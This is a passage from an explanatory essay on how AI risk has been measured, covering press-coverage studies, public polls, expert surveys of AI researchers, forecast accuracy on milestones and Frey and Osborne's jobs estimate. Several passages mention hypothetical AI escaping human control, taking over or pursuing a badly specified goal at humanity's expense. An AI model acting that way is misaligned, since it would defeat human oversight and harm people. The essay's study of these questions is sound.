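Zhang and Dafoe then listed 13 problems that AI might create for governments and companies to manage. Respondents gave the highest ratings to surveillance, data privacy, cyber attacks and the spread of fake or harmful content online. Three of these involve people using AI against other people, and violations of data privacy often do too. Fast and Horvitz's list included none of the four.

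### Whether headlines stand in for opinion

Fast and Horvitz made one direct check on whether their results applied outside the *Times*. They used their labelled paragraphs to train a simple statistical model to detect talk of losing control from the words in a passage, then ran it on every post from 2010 to 2015 on the discussion website Reddit that mentioned "artificial intelligence". In a hand-checked sample of 100 posts, the model's precision was 0.8. The share of posts about loss of control followed the same upward trend as in the newspaper.

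This is some evidence that ordinary people were discussing the subject more, but the check is not very independent. The model was trained on *Times* articles to recognize discussion of loss of control, so it was best at finding posts written like journalism. Reddit users also post and discuss news stories, so more coverage would produce more posts even if nobody became more worried.

Fast and Horvitz say that polls from 2015 and 2016 support their findings, showing more optimism than pessimism but "increasing existential fear and worry about jobs". They also note that these polls had not been repeated over time, and a single poll cannot show an increase. One of the polls, by the British Science Association, found that about one in three people thought AI was a threat to humanity.

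The Eurobarometer allows a better comparison, at least for general mood and for jobs. Coverage of work in the *Times* became gloomier in the years when Europeans became less comfortable with robot colleagues. In general mood, however, optimistic articles kept their lead over pessimistic ones while European approval slipped. About twice as many Europeans had a positive view as a negative one in 2017, which is similar to the ratio of optimistic to pessimistic articles, but this may be a coincidence. When Pew asked Americans about jobs that year, it found roughly the opposite ratio. The questions that Gnambs and Appel analysed do not mention loss of control, so they can't be used to check whether public opinion matched the most striking trend in the *Times*.

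Counting mentions also gives an article that raises a fear in order to calm it the same weight as one that spreads it. For example, Fast and Horvitz quote the *Times* story of July 2009 about the Asilomar meeting as evidence of growing concern about loss of control, even though the researchers in it were mostly sceptical.

One American newspaper is also a poor guide to other countries. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) summarises a comparison of 27 Chinese and 30 American newspaper articles about AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, in which the Chinese articles more often presented the program as no threat. It also describes a survey of more than 10,000 people in eight countries, in which worry was prominent in the United States, Canada and Australia, while people in India, Brazil and Nigeria were more excited.

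Press counts are still useful for dating when a subject enters public conversation, but much less useful for estimating how many people hold a fear, or how strongly. Even the timing doesn't show who influenced whom. Neri and Cozman, cited in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025), argue that experts' public statements made people more aware of existential risk, without any actual incident behind it. If so, part of what Fast and Horvitz measured was press coverage of statements by a few prominent people.

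### The same worries in 2025 and 2026

Every year since 2021, Pew has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both, though the question has varied slightly. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) reports that the share who were more concerned than excited was 37 per cent in 2021 and 38 per cent in 2022, jumped to 52 per cent in 2023, and has stayed between 50 and 52 per cent since. The jump followed the release of ChatGPT at the end of 2022.

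Newspaper headlines about AI also became more numerous and more negative after ChatGPT's release, according to a study by Sanguinetti and Palomo that both papers by Brauner and colleagues describe. This time press and public moved together, though both may have been reacting to the chatbot. Oddly, public concern then levelled off for three years while AI improved enormously. Perhaps most people formed their opinion when they first encountered the technology. Pew's three answer options may also hide a change, because someone who was mildly concerned in 2023 and is frightened in 2026 would choose the same one both times.

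*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares Pew's survey with four others from 2026, all of which drew their participants at random. Roser left out polls of volunteers because they can be badly wrong. In one such poll, 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but only 3 per cent did when Pew asked a random sample. In all five surveys, more people were negative about AI than positive, though the size of the gap depended on the wording. Many people chose a middle answer when pollsters offered one, and only 9 per cent in the Pew and Gallup surveys gave a positive answer. When Quinnipiac University asked in March whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's daily lives, 34 per cent said good and 55 per cent said harm.

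Jobs remain a leading worry. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 37 countries, which also found concern about AI especially widespread in rich countries. In Europe, however, fewer people agreed that robots and AI steal jobs in 2024 than in any of the three survey rounds of the 2010s. By then, Europeans had more specific objections. Seventy-eight per cent disliked the idea of employers using digital technologies, including AI, to fire workers automatically, and 74 per cent thought it important to prohibit fully automated decisions at work.

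Pollsters now routinely ask about human control of AI. In September 2026 the AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 American adults. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, Labow (2026) reports that 64 per cent held that view. Eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control, and as many wanted it to prioritise protecting workers. Seventy-six per cent of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, compared with 54 per cent of Republicans, but similar shares of both parties wanted human control to be a priority.

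In the same month, Quinnipiac asked Americans how concerned they were that "future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival". *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reports that 38 per cent were very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned. The combined 73 per cent is far above the one in three in the 2015 British poll, but the polls asked different questions in different countries, so the comparison does not prove that the fear has doubled. The words "could potentially" also make it easier to express concern, and people were answering shortly after prominent warnings about rogue AI agents.

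Quinnipiac also asked Americans whether they worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. Fifty-two per cent chose misuse by humans and 33 per cent chose autonomous agents, though many of those who chose misuse are presumably worried about both. In 2018, most of the problems that Zhang and Dafoe's respondents rated highest were also things that people do with AI. The public's emphasis on misuse therefore goes back at least eight years, and it resembles the AAAI panel's in 2009.

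### Experts and the public

If the public is more worried than the specialists, one side may be misjudging the danger. For a 2025 paper, Brauner and colleagues surveyed 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academics who work on AI, using 71 short statements about what AI might do in the next ten years. Each person rated a random 15 of the statements on how likely the development was, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was, and how good or bad it was overall. The results are reported on a scale from −100 to +100.

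| Average rating | Academics | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 25 | 13 |
| Risk | 19 | 35 |
| Benefit | 15 | −5 |
| Overall value | −4 | −20 |

The academics expected more to happen than the public did, and feared it less. In a statistical model of the overall ratings, perceived benefit counted about three times as much as perceived risk for the academics, but only twice as much for the public. But even the academics rated these futures slightly below zero on average.

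The public and the academics largely agreed about which developments were more likely than others. Among the exceptions, the public thought it more likely than the academics did that AI will destroy humanity and that humans can no longer control it. The academics thought it more likely that AI will improve people's health, but also that it will prefer certain groups of people. Such bias was one of the two worries that Fast and Horvitz had left off their list.

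Some of the gap may have little to do with expertise. Ninety-three of the 119 academics were men, while the public sample was older and almost evenly split between the sexes. Gnambs and Appel had found that men and people with more years of education were more positive about robots. Brauner and colleagues recruited their academics through their own contacts and from researchers with recent publications, and only 57 of the academics called themselves experts or recognised authorities. Each academic rated 15 statements, so about 25 academics judged any one statement, and the average for a single item such as the destruction of humanity is rough. These limits are a reason not to treat the academics' ratings as the correct answer, though they don't make the public's fears better founded.

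The German data also show why a poll of worries is hard to use in a risk assessment. In their 2024 paper, Brauner and colleagues found that the public's ratings of risk and benefit accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in how good or bad people thought the 71 developments would be. How likely people thought a development was made no significant difference. That is sensible, since a catastrophe is bad even if it is improbable. But most polls ask only how concerned people are, and Kaplan and Garrick's table also requires the likelihood. One person who is very concerned about human survival may put the danger at one in ten and another at one in ten thousand, and Quinnipiac would count them together.

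Zhang and Dafoe asked Americans how likely high-level machine intelligence was to arrive, but not how likely it was to do harm. In 2018 the median American gave it a 54 per cent chance of existing by 2028. AI researchers surveyed around that time expected it much later.

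## What AI researchers expected when they were polled

The AAAI panel's 2009 report gave no dates or probabilities, and the obvious way to get some was to ask researchers. In industries such as nuclear power, expert elicitation is slow. An analyst recruits perhaps a dozen specialists, agrees with them on an exact definition of the event, and asks each for a low, a middle and a high estimate. The analyst also tests them on questions with known answers, and can give more weight to those who judge their own uncertainty well. Pollsters of AI researchers kept the definition and the three estimates, but they wrote to hundreds of people and dropped the test. A good test would have been hard to devise. Experts have no track record in predicting general AI, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out, so nobody can check whether events they call 50 per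 cent likely happen half the time.

### Polls before 2012

In 1972 Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, asked 67 British and American computer scientists how long it would take computers to show adult human-level intelligence. Seventeen per cent chose 20 years, 19 per cent chose 50 and 25 per cent chose more than 50. Michie also asked about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered called it negligible, and most of the rest called it substantial. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) recovered these results from a graph and a few lines in one of Michie's articles.

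They also obtained unpublished votes from a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College that marked fifty years of AI research. Of 123 people who answered a question about when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 41 per cent chose "more than 50 years" and another 41 per cent chose "never". Three years later, Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel polled 21 people at a conference on artificial general intelligence, who gave even odds of a machine doing Nobel-quality research by 2045. The results differed because the two conferences attracted different people, as AI had not advanced nearly enough in three years to explain the difference.

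### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

The philosopher Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom wanted a larger and more varied sample. Between November 2012 and May 2013 they sent a short questionnaire to about 550 people in four groups. One group had attended a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, and many of its members were critical of large claims about easy progress. Another had attended two conferences on general AI in Oxford in December 2012, and most of its members wanted the field to return to that goal. The other two groups were a Greek association of published AI researchers and the 100 most cited living authors in AI.

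They defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine that matches or beats a typical person at most human professions. They coined the term because existing terms, such as "singularity", would have associated the questionnaire with a particular camp. They later regretted leaving "most professions" vague, since it could mean most kinds of job or the jobs that most people do.

Each person estimated the years by which HLMI would have a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of existing, assuming no serious disruption to science. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. The mean for a 50 per cent chance was much later, 2081, because people could enter any year up to 5000 and a few very late answers raised it. The averages exclude seven people who said the chance would never reach 50 per cent.

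Respondents then assumed that HLMI would exist one day and divided 100 per cent among five long-run outcomes for humanity. On average they gave 13 per cent to "on balance bad" and 18 per cent to "extremely bad", described in the questionnaire as an existential catastrophe. Müller and Bostrom summarise the combined 31 per cent as a chance of about one in three.

| Group | Replies | Even odds of HLMI by | Bad or extremely bad |
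|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory conference | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 35% |
| General AI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 36% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 19% |
| Most cited authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 21% |
| Everyone | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 31% |

People at the general AI conferences supplied 72 of the 170 replies, so they pulled the overall figure towards their own 36 per cent. Weighting the four groups equally gives an average of (35 + 36 + 19 + 21) ÷ 4, or about 28 per cent. Counting only the Greek researchers and the most cited authors gives about 20 per cent. A different mix of respondents could therefore have changed "one in three" to "one in five". The groups differed proportionally more about the worst outcome, to which people at the general AI conferences gave 24 per cent and the most cited authors 8 per cent.

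None of these averages is the correct one, because there is no agreed definition of an expert on the future of AI. Someone who attends a conference on general AI has probably thought about it for longer than a much-cited specialist in a field like computer vision, but is also more likely to have come because they already thought general AI was near or dangerous. We can't tell from the poll how much attendees' answers reflect greater knowledge and how much they reflect the beliefs that led them to attend.

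People also chose whether to reply. Response rates were 49 and 65 per cent at the conferences Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted, against 29 per cent among the most cited authors and 10 per cent in Greece. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a famous critic of AI, refused to answer "such a biased questionnaire". To find out whether other sceptics had stayed away, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 non-respondents by e-mail and got three more replies. The two from the most cited authors expected HLMI earlier than their group did, but two replies are too few to conclude much from.

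Müller and Bostrom also asked which lines of research would contribute most to HLMI and let people choose several. Forty-eight per cent chose cognitive science and 40 per cent chose artificial neural networks. The survey took place in the months after a neural network had won the ImageNet contest. Neural networks later produced nearly all the progress that led people to revise their forecasts, which suggests caution about the respondents' foresight.

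Müller and Bostrom say that they wanted to gauge perceptions, not to produce well-founded predictions. They therefore conclude only that if experts think superintelligence may come within decades and may well be bad, somebody should study the risk. Even a 20 per cent chance supports that conclusion. The poll's results are less adequate as inputs to a risk model, though some analysts later used them that way.

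### The survey of 2016

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and four colleagues tried to avoid handpicking groups to survey. They wrote to all 1,634 people they could contact who had published at either of two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 replied. They did not mention the survey's subject in the invitation, so that people with strong views about it would be no more likely than others to take part (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*).

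In a 2016 survey, Katja Grace and her colleagues defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This was stricter than Müller and Bostrom's definition, which required machines only to do most professions as well as a typical human. The researchers surveyed gave HLMI a 10 per cent chance within nine years and a 50 per cent chance within 45, or by 2061. Toby Walsh asked other AI experts and roboticists a very similar question, and their median dates for a 50 per cent chance were 2061 and 2065 respectively.

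The date of 2061 comes from an average of the researchers' forecasts, not from their median answer. Each researcher gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, showing that person's probability of HLMI by every future year, and averaged all the curves. The average curve crosses 50 per cent in 2061. Extreme answers still count under this method, but it can produce a date that nobody believes in. If half the researchers saw a 50 per cent chance of HLMI within 15 years and the other half within 150, the average curve would probably cross 50 per cent somewhere in between.

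In a 2016 survey, researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arriving within 30 years, and those who had taken it in North America gave the same odds within 74 years. Seniority and number of citations made no clear difference to the forecasts. Chinese and American undergraduate courses are unlikely to differ much in what they teach about when HLMI will arrive, so the gap probably reflects general attitudes to technology more than evidence.

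The median researcher gave a 20 per cent chance that the long-run consequences would be extremely good and a 5 per cent chance that they would be extremely bad, such as human extinction. Five per cent is 500,000 times the crude limit that Price suggested for a technology that threatens the species. It is lower than the 18 per cent in Müller and Bostrom's poll, but partly because the polls reported different averages. Müller and Bostrom used the mean, which a very worried minority can raise, while Grace and colleagues used the median, which doesn't depend on how worried that minority is.

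Forty-eight per cent of the researchers wanted society to give more priority to research on minimising the risks of AI, and 12 per cent wanted less. Grace and colleagues also showed them an argument by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, that a highly capable machine with a badly specified goal will sacrifice whatever the goal leaves out. Seventy per cent called this at least a moderately important problem, but 63 per cent thought working on it now was less valuable than working on other problems in the field.

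### One event, two dates

Grace and colleagues asked some of the researchers when machines would be able to do every *occupation*, rather than every *task*, better and more cheaply than people. They called this full automation of labour. These researchers gave it even odds of happening within 122 years.

If an occupation is a set of tasks, machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. Full automation should then arrive no later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but researchers predicted it would arrive 77 years later. Their forecasts were inconsistent as a group, although individual researchers may not have been, because different people answered the two questions. The 77-year gap was larger than the 44-year gap between the forecasts of Asian and North American researchers.

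The design of the questionnaire may explain part of the gap. Before the question on full automation, researchers estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), which covers later rounds, reports that respondents also had to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Picturing a difficult job in detail probably brings many obstacles to mind, while the abstract phrase "every task" in the HLMI question brings few. The HLMI question also told respondents to assume that scientific work would continue undisturbed, and the full automation question did not. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what accounts for the gap.

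The answers about AI research are particularly odd because they are inconsistent with the answers about HLMI. In 2016 the researchers as a group expected machines to surpass people at all tasks in 45 years. Those tasks include AI research, yet researchers from Europe expected machines to be able to do the job of an AI researcher in 80 years, those from Asia in 109 and those from North America in 124.

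The researchers' forecasts also depended on how the question was phrased. Half of them gave the year in which an event would reach a certain probability, and half gave the probability that it would have happened by a certain year. The two formats should produce the same forecast, but fixing the year consistently produced later dates. In 2023, people given fixed probabilities forecast a 50% chance of HLMI within 17 years, while for people given fixed years it was 34 years. Grace and colleagues average the two because nobody has established which is more accurate. That is a sensible compromise, but using only one format would have moved the published date by years.

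### Etzioni's poll and the reply to it

Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought that Müller and Bostrom had asked the wrong people. In March 2016 he had AAAI put a single question to 193 of its fellows, whom the association elects for their contributions to the field. The question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when they thought we would achieve it. Of the 80 who replied, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5 per cent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent chose more than 25 years and 25 per cent chose never. Etzioni published the results that September in *MIT Technology Review*, under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He combined the last two groups and concluded that 92.5 per cent of respondents placed superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon.

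Allan Dafoe, one of Grace's co-authors, and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine in November. They pointed out that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would come, not whether it was a threat, and had treated any answer of more than 25 years as a sign that the expert was not worried. Russell was one of the fellows who had answered "more than 25 years". They added that Bostrom had described the dates in his own poll as probably too early. Etzioni's interpretation therefore implied that Russell and Bostrom were not worried about superintelligence, though both had spent years warning about it.

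The reply is convincing about the headline, and the two polls also barely disagree on timing. Müller and Bostrom's median respondent expected HLMI around 2040 and gave superintelligence only a 10 per cent chance of following within two years. Someone with those views would also have chosen "more than 25 years" in the 2016 poll.

The one serious challenge in Etzioni's result is that a quarter of respondents said "never". Only 4 per cent of Müller and Bostrom's respondents said that the probability of HLMI would never reach 50 per cent. Etzioni asked about superintelligence, which is a stronger condition, so some extra doubt is natural, but the gap also fits Dreyfus's refusal. People who think the idea is confused may answer a single question from their professional association but ignore a longer questionnaire from Oxford. If so, the Oxford poll missed many of them.

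### The later rounds

Grace and her colleagues repeated their survey in the summer of 2022 and in October 2023, with nearly identical questions. The 2023 round recruited researchers who had published in any of six venues, up from two, and 2,778 responded.

| Round | Replies | Even odds of HLMI | Even odds of full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
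| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The expected date of HLMI moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, and by 13 years between 2022 and 2023. ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys. The larger sample doesn't seem to explain the jump, since researchers from the four new venues held similar opinions to the rest. Researchers apparently revised their expectations after seeing a striking product. That was reasonable, but it means that those polled in 2022 had not allowed for an advance only months away. Selman had described his colleagues revising their expectations in the same way after 2012.

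Opinions about the outcome moved much less. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the answers to a 2023 question about the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median of 1,321 answers was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of researchers in that round gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Sixty-eight per cent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad one.

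Newspapers widely reported the 5 per cent figure in January 2024. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argues that the survey was biased towards alarm. AI Impacts answers in the *FAQ* on its methods that it has kept every wording in each round, reports how much the answers depend on wording, and has compared respondents with non-respondents on the details it could look up. These checks would reveal if the sample had too many professors or too few women, but not if it had too many worried people, because nobody can look up how worried a non-respondent is.

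Two groups that plainly selected themselves show how much self-selection could matter. In the Harvard study, people attending a public event on existential risk from AI answered an adapted version of the 2023 question before the event began. Their mean answer was 50.5 per cent, about three times the researchers' mean. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, half of the forecasters expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome. Most of them had worked in or studied AI, usually for five years or less. The Grace surveys look fairly representative by comparison, but the response rate in 2016 was 21 per cent, so milder self-selection cannot be ruled out.

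### Polls from 2025 and 2026

Grace's team also surveyed researchers in 2024. In *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, AlexChalk (2025) asked a forum for newer figures on extinction risk. Grace replied in July 2025 that the 2024 results "should be out soon". Other groups have tried different survey designs.

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began a panel that answers new questions in repeated rounds. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the first three rounds, which covered general progress, scientific discovery, and the adoption and social effects of AI. As well as experts, the panel includes "superforecasters", most of whom ranked in the top 2 per cent for accuracy in a large forecasting tournament. Because the institute questions the same people repeatedly, and some questions concern events only a few years away, it can find out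 which of them forecast accurately, which one-off polls could not do.

One of the panel's results also shows how survey answers can be misread. Experts read several scenarios for 2030 and estimated what share of the panel would eventually say that each one matched events best. The average for the "rapid progress" scenario was 23 per cent, which the institute's report first presented as a probability. According to a discussion under *Introducing LEAP*, critics objected and the institute corrected the wording. The critics were right, because an expert who was certain that progress would be moderate could still answer 23 per cent if they expected that share of their colleagues to call it rapid.

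*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their estimates after seeing the group's responses. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks. Under business as usual, they gave 18 of the risks more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. With pragmatic precautions, five still exceeded 10 per cent: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and concentration of power. This is much closer to a risk assessment than a date for HLMI is, because it covers specific scenarios and estimates how likely each is with and without precautions. But an outcome counted as "catastrophic" if it caused either more than a million deaths or a financial loss above $100 billion. These figures are therefore not comparable with the 5 per cent for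 extinction, since a bad year for computer security might cause that much financial loss without causing anywhere near a million deaths.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reports the newest poll, in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favour slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems. In 2016, fewer than half of Grace's respondents wanted safety research to have a higher priority, a far milder demand. The two polls used different questions and samples, so comparing them shows at most the direction in which opinion has moved.

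Some individual researchers have given higher estimates than any poll average. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, notes that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of human extinction at about 50 per cent, with no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 per cent within three years if there is neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown. These estimates cannot be averaged with each other or with the survey results because each is an answer to a different question.

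### How the old forecasts have fared

There was good reason to doubt all such dates before the first of them arrived. In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI going back to 1950. More than a third put it about 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were made. Experts' predictions looked no different from those of amateurs, or from old predictions that had already failed. A date 20 years away is convenient for predictors because it is near enough to be exciting but far enough away that they will rarely have to answer for it.

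Müller and Bostrom knew of this pattern. Their own median of 2040, about 27 years ahead, is uncomfortably close to it, but the 2016 survey's 45 years is not. Armstrong and Sotala relied on predictions that people had chosen to publish, which are probably bolder than the answers researchers give when asked. Their evidence is still a good reason not to assume that people who are expert at building AI can predict when it will reach human level.

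In 2016, Grace and colleagues asked researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, each with a written description. The researchers expected 20 of them within ten years. Critics can check these specific forecasts more easily, and enough time has passed to compare some of them with events.

| Milestone | Even odds in 2016 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | Early 2020 | The program Pluribus beat elite professionals in 2019 |
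| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant | Early 2022 | Robots were still much slower in 2022 |
| Write simple algorithms in the language Python | Mid-2024 | OpenAI's Codex did this in 2021 |
| Write a school history essay that earns high marks | Early 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-4 got the top grade in an American history exam with essays in 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | DeepSeekMath-V2 beat the best human score in 2025 |

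The researchers' forecasts for poker and simple programming were a little late or about right, and their forecast for laundry was too early. They were much further off on the Putnam, an annual contest for North American undergraduates. DeepSeek's model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best student scored 90, about 24 years before the researchers' even-odds date.

Researchers expected only one of these intellectual milestones, research mathematics, to take even longer. They gave even odds that in 43 years, or around 2060, AI would routinely and autonomously devise and prove theorems worthy of the top journals. By late 2026 AI had far exceeded the part of this milestone that concerns proving theorems. Live Science, in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026), reports that in September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which about 10,000 AI agents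 had found in 88 hours. The problem concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. Klainerman cites a collection of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released in October. About half of new mathematics papers disclose a contribution from AI, according to *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026).

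The rest of the milestone is harder to judge. People posed the Navier–Stokes problem, so solving it is no evidence that AI can decide which theorems are worth proving. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work, which the company denies. If he is right, the discovery may have been less autonomous. Even on a strict reading, AI reached most of the milestone more than thirty years before the date by which researchers gave it a 50% chance.

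The 2016 forecasts seem to follow how hard each task is for a person, with folding a shirt expected before winning the Putnam, but for machines the order was nearly the reverse. A program can practise on millions of mathematical problems and check its own answers, but it has no comparable way to practise folding clothes. This pattern counts against the forecasts in a way that a single early arrival would not, because someone who gives even odds of an event by 2050 also gives it some chance of happening by 2025.

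Researchers did not expect this even when it was close. By 2022 and 2023 they had moved their forecasts later for 15 of 18 tasks from the 2016 survey. Part of that shift may be spurious, because Grace and colleagues kept asking about tasks that AI could arguably do already, and a forecast for something already achieved is bound to be late. But the 2023 respondents also expected solving a Millennium Prize problem, such as Navier–Stokes, to take more than ten years, and it took less than three.

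In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about the same prize problems, and the answers varied widely. According to the 2026 review of forecasting, a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81 per cent chance of solving one by 2040, and another quarter gave it only 30 per cent. The Brier score, a standard way to score such forecasts, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores zero, and always saying 50 per cent scores 0.25. If AI solves one of the problems by 2040, the experts at 81 per cent will score 0.04 and those at 30 per cent will score 0.49. A bold guesser can be lucky on one question, but a few dozen questions could identify the better forecasters.

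The 5 per cent chance of extinction cannot be checked in the same way, because it has no deadline. It could be far too high or far too low. The missed dates do affect another answer from 2016. Most researchers then thought that Russell's problem could wait, and the best reason to think so was that capable machines seemed a long way off. In mathematics, at least, they had much less time than they thought.

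## The estimate that 47 per cent of American jobs were at risk

The economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine learning researcher Michael Osborne asked which existing jobs machines could soon take over, three years before Grace and colleagues first surveyed researchers about when machines would be able to do every job. *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) estimated that 47 per cent of American employment was at high risk, and this became one of the most quoted numbers of the decade.

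Economists had mostly assumed that computers replace people in routine work, where a programmer can write down the rules. In 2004 two of them, Levy and Murnane, gave turning left across oncoming traffic as an example of a task whose rules nobody was likely to find. In 2010 Google announced that it had self-driving cars. Frey and Osborne concluded that machine learning, given enough data, could automate almost any task unless a few specific engineering problems stood in the way.

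### From 70 labels to 702 scores

Frey and Osborne worked from O\*NET, a database developed for the US Department of Labor that describes what people in each occupation do. They could match 702 occupations to employment figures, and these occupations covered 97 per cent of American jobs.

At a workshop in Oxford, Frey and Osborne and a group of machine learning researchers read descriptions of some American occupations. They asked whether state-of-the-art equipment could do the work, given enough data. They labelled an occupation 1 if they thought machines could do all its tasks, and 0 otherwise. They labelled only the 70 occupations they felt most confident about, and gave 37 of them a 1.

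Frey and Osborne scored the rest using nine O\*NET measures of what they thought would be hard to automate. Finger dexterity, manual dexterity and working in cramped spaces stand for perception and handling objects. Originality and knowledge of the fine arts stand for creativity. Social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others stand for social intelligence. Most of the measures rate the level an occupation requires. For manual dexterity, screwing in a light bulb is low, packing oranges quickly is medium and open-heart surgery is high.

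They then trained a statistical model, called a Gaussian process classifier, on the 70 labelled occupations. It works on the assumption that occupations with similar ratings are similarly easy to automate. From an occupation's nine ratings it calculates a number *f*, which can be positive or negative, and converts it into a probability:

P(automatable) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*f*)).

An *f* of 0 gives a probability of 50 per cent, and an *f* of 2 gives 88 per cent. The model also produced new scores for the 70 labelled occupations, and some of those scores contradicted the labels.

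| Occupation | Label given by hand | Model's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians and surgeons | Not automatable | 0.4% |
| Mathematicians | None | 4.7% |
| Surveyors | Automatable | 38% |
| Delivery drivers | Automatable | 69% |
| Waiters and waitresses | Not automatable | 94% |
| Accountants and auditors | Automatable | 94% |
| Cashiers | Automatable | 97% |

To test the model, Frey and Osborne trained it on half of the labelled occupations and had it predict the labels of the other half, repeating this a hundred times with different halves. Given one occupation labelled automatable and one labelled not, it gave the first a higher probability of being automatable about nine times in ten. This is a good result, but it only measures agreement with the people at the workshop, so the model would have learned any mistaken belief they shared about what machines could do.

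Finally, Frey and Osborne called an occupation high-risk if its probability was at least 70 per cent. These occupations made up 47 per cent of employment. Another 19 per cent of employment fell between 30 and 70 per cent, including the delivery drivers, whom the workshop had labelled automatable. The choice of 70 per cent was arbitrary and made a large difference. In *Behind the headline number*, Coelli and Borland (2019) got 64 per cent of jobs with a cut-off of 50 per cent, and 31 per cent with a cut-off of 90 per cent.

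### What the number measures

The 47 per cent is an estimate of technical feasibility. Frey and Osborne left out wages, the price of machines, regulation, public resistance and any new jobs that technology might create, and they said they made no attempt to estimate how many jobs would actually be automated. A score of 94 per cent for waiters therefore does not mean that a waiter has a 94 per cent chance of being out of work by some date. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, the study identifies a hazard but gives neither the likelihood of job losses nor their consequences.

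Frey and Osborne made the number easy to misread. They wrote that automation of the high-risk jobs could come "relatively soon, perhaps over the next decade or two", and that readers could treat the probabilities as "a rough timeline". Their method does not support a timeline, because no one at the workshop estimated dates.

The American Action Forum, a think tank, says that the *Washington Post*, *The Economist* and others cited the study. The forum itself describes the result as a prediction that 47 per cent of jobs "could be lost". In *Should we believe headlines claiming nearly half of all jobs will be lost*, published in The Conversation, the Melbourne economists Coelli and Borland traced most headlines about massive job losses to this study and added that it led to calls for a universal basic income. Other researchers applied the American scores to other countries, assuming that an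 occupation involves the same work everywhere, and got 35 per cent for Finland, 59 for Germany and 77 for China.

Osborne and Frey (2018), in *Automation and the future of work*, protested that their study "wasn't even a prediction". *Robot-proof* (2019), a magazine article from their own institution, the Oxford Martin School, called it a startling prediction. Osborne and Frey compared the situation with 1900, when more than 40 per cent of American workers were in agriculture. The share is now below 2 per cent, but unemployment did not rise to 40 per cent. The comparison is fair but limited, because that change took most of a century, and people would have much less time to adjust if the same thing happened in twenty years.

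### The reply that found 9 per cent

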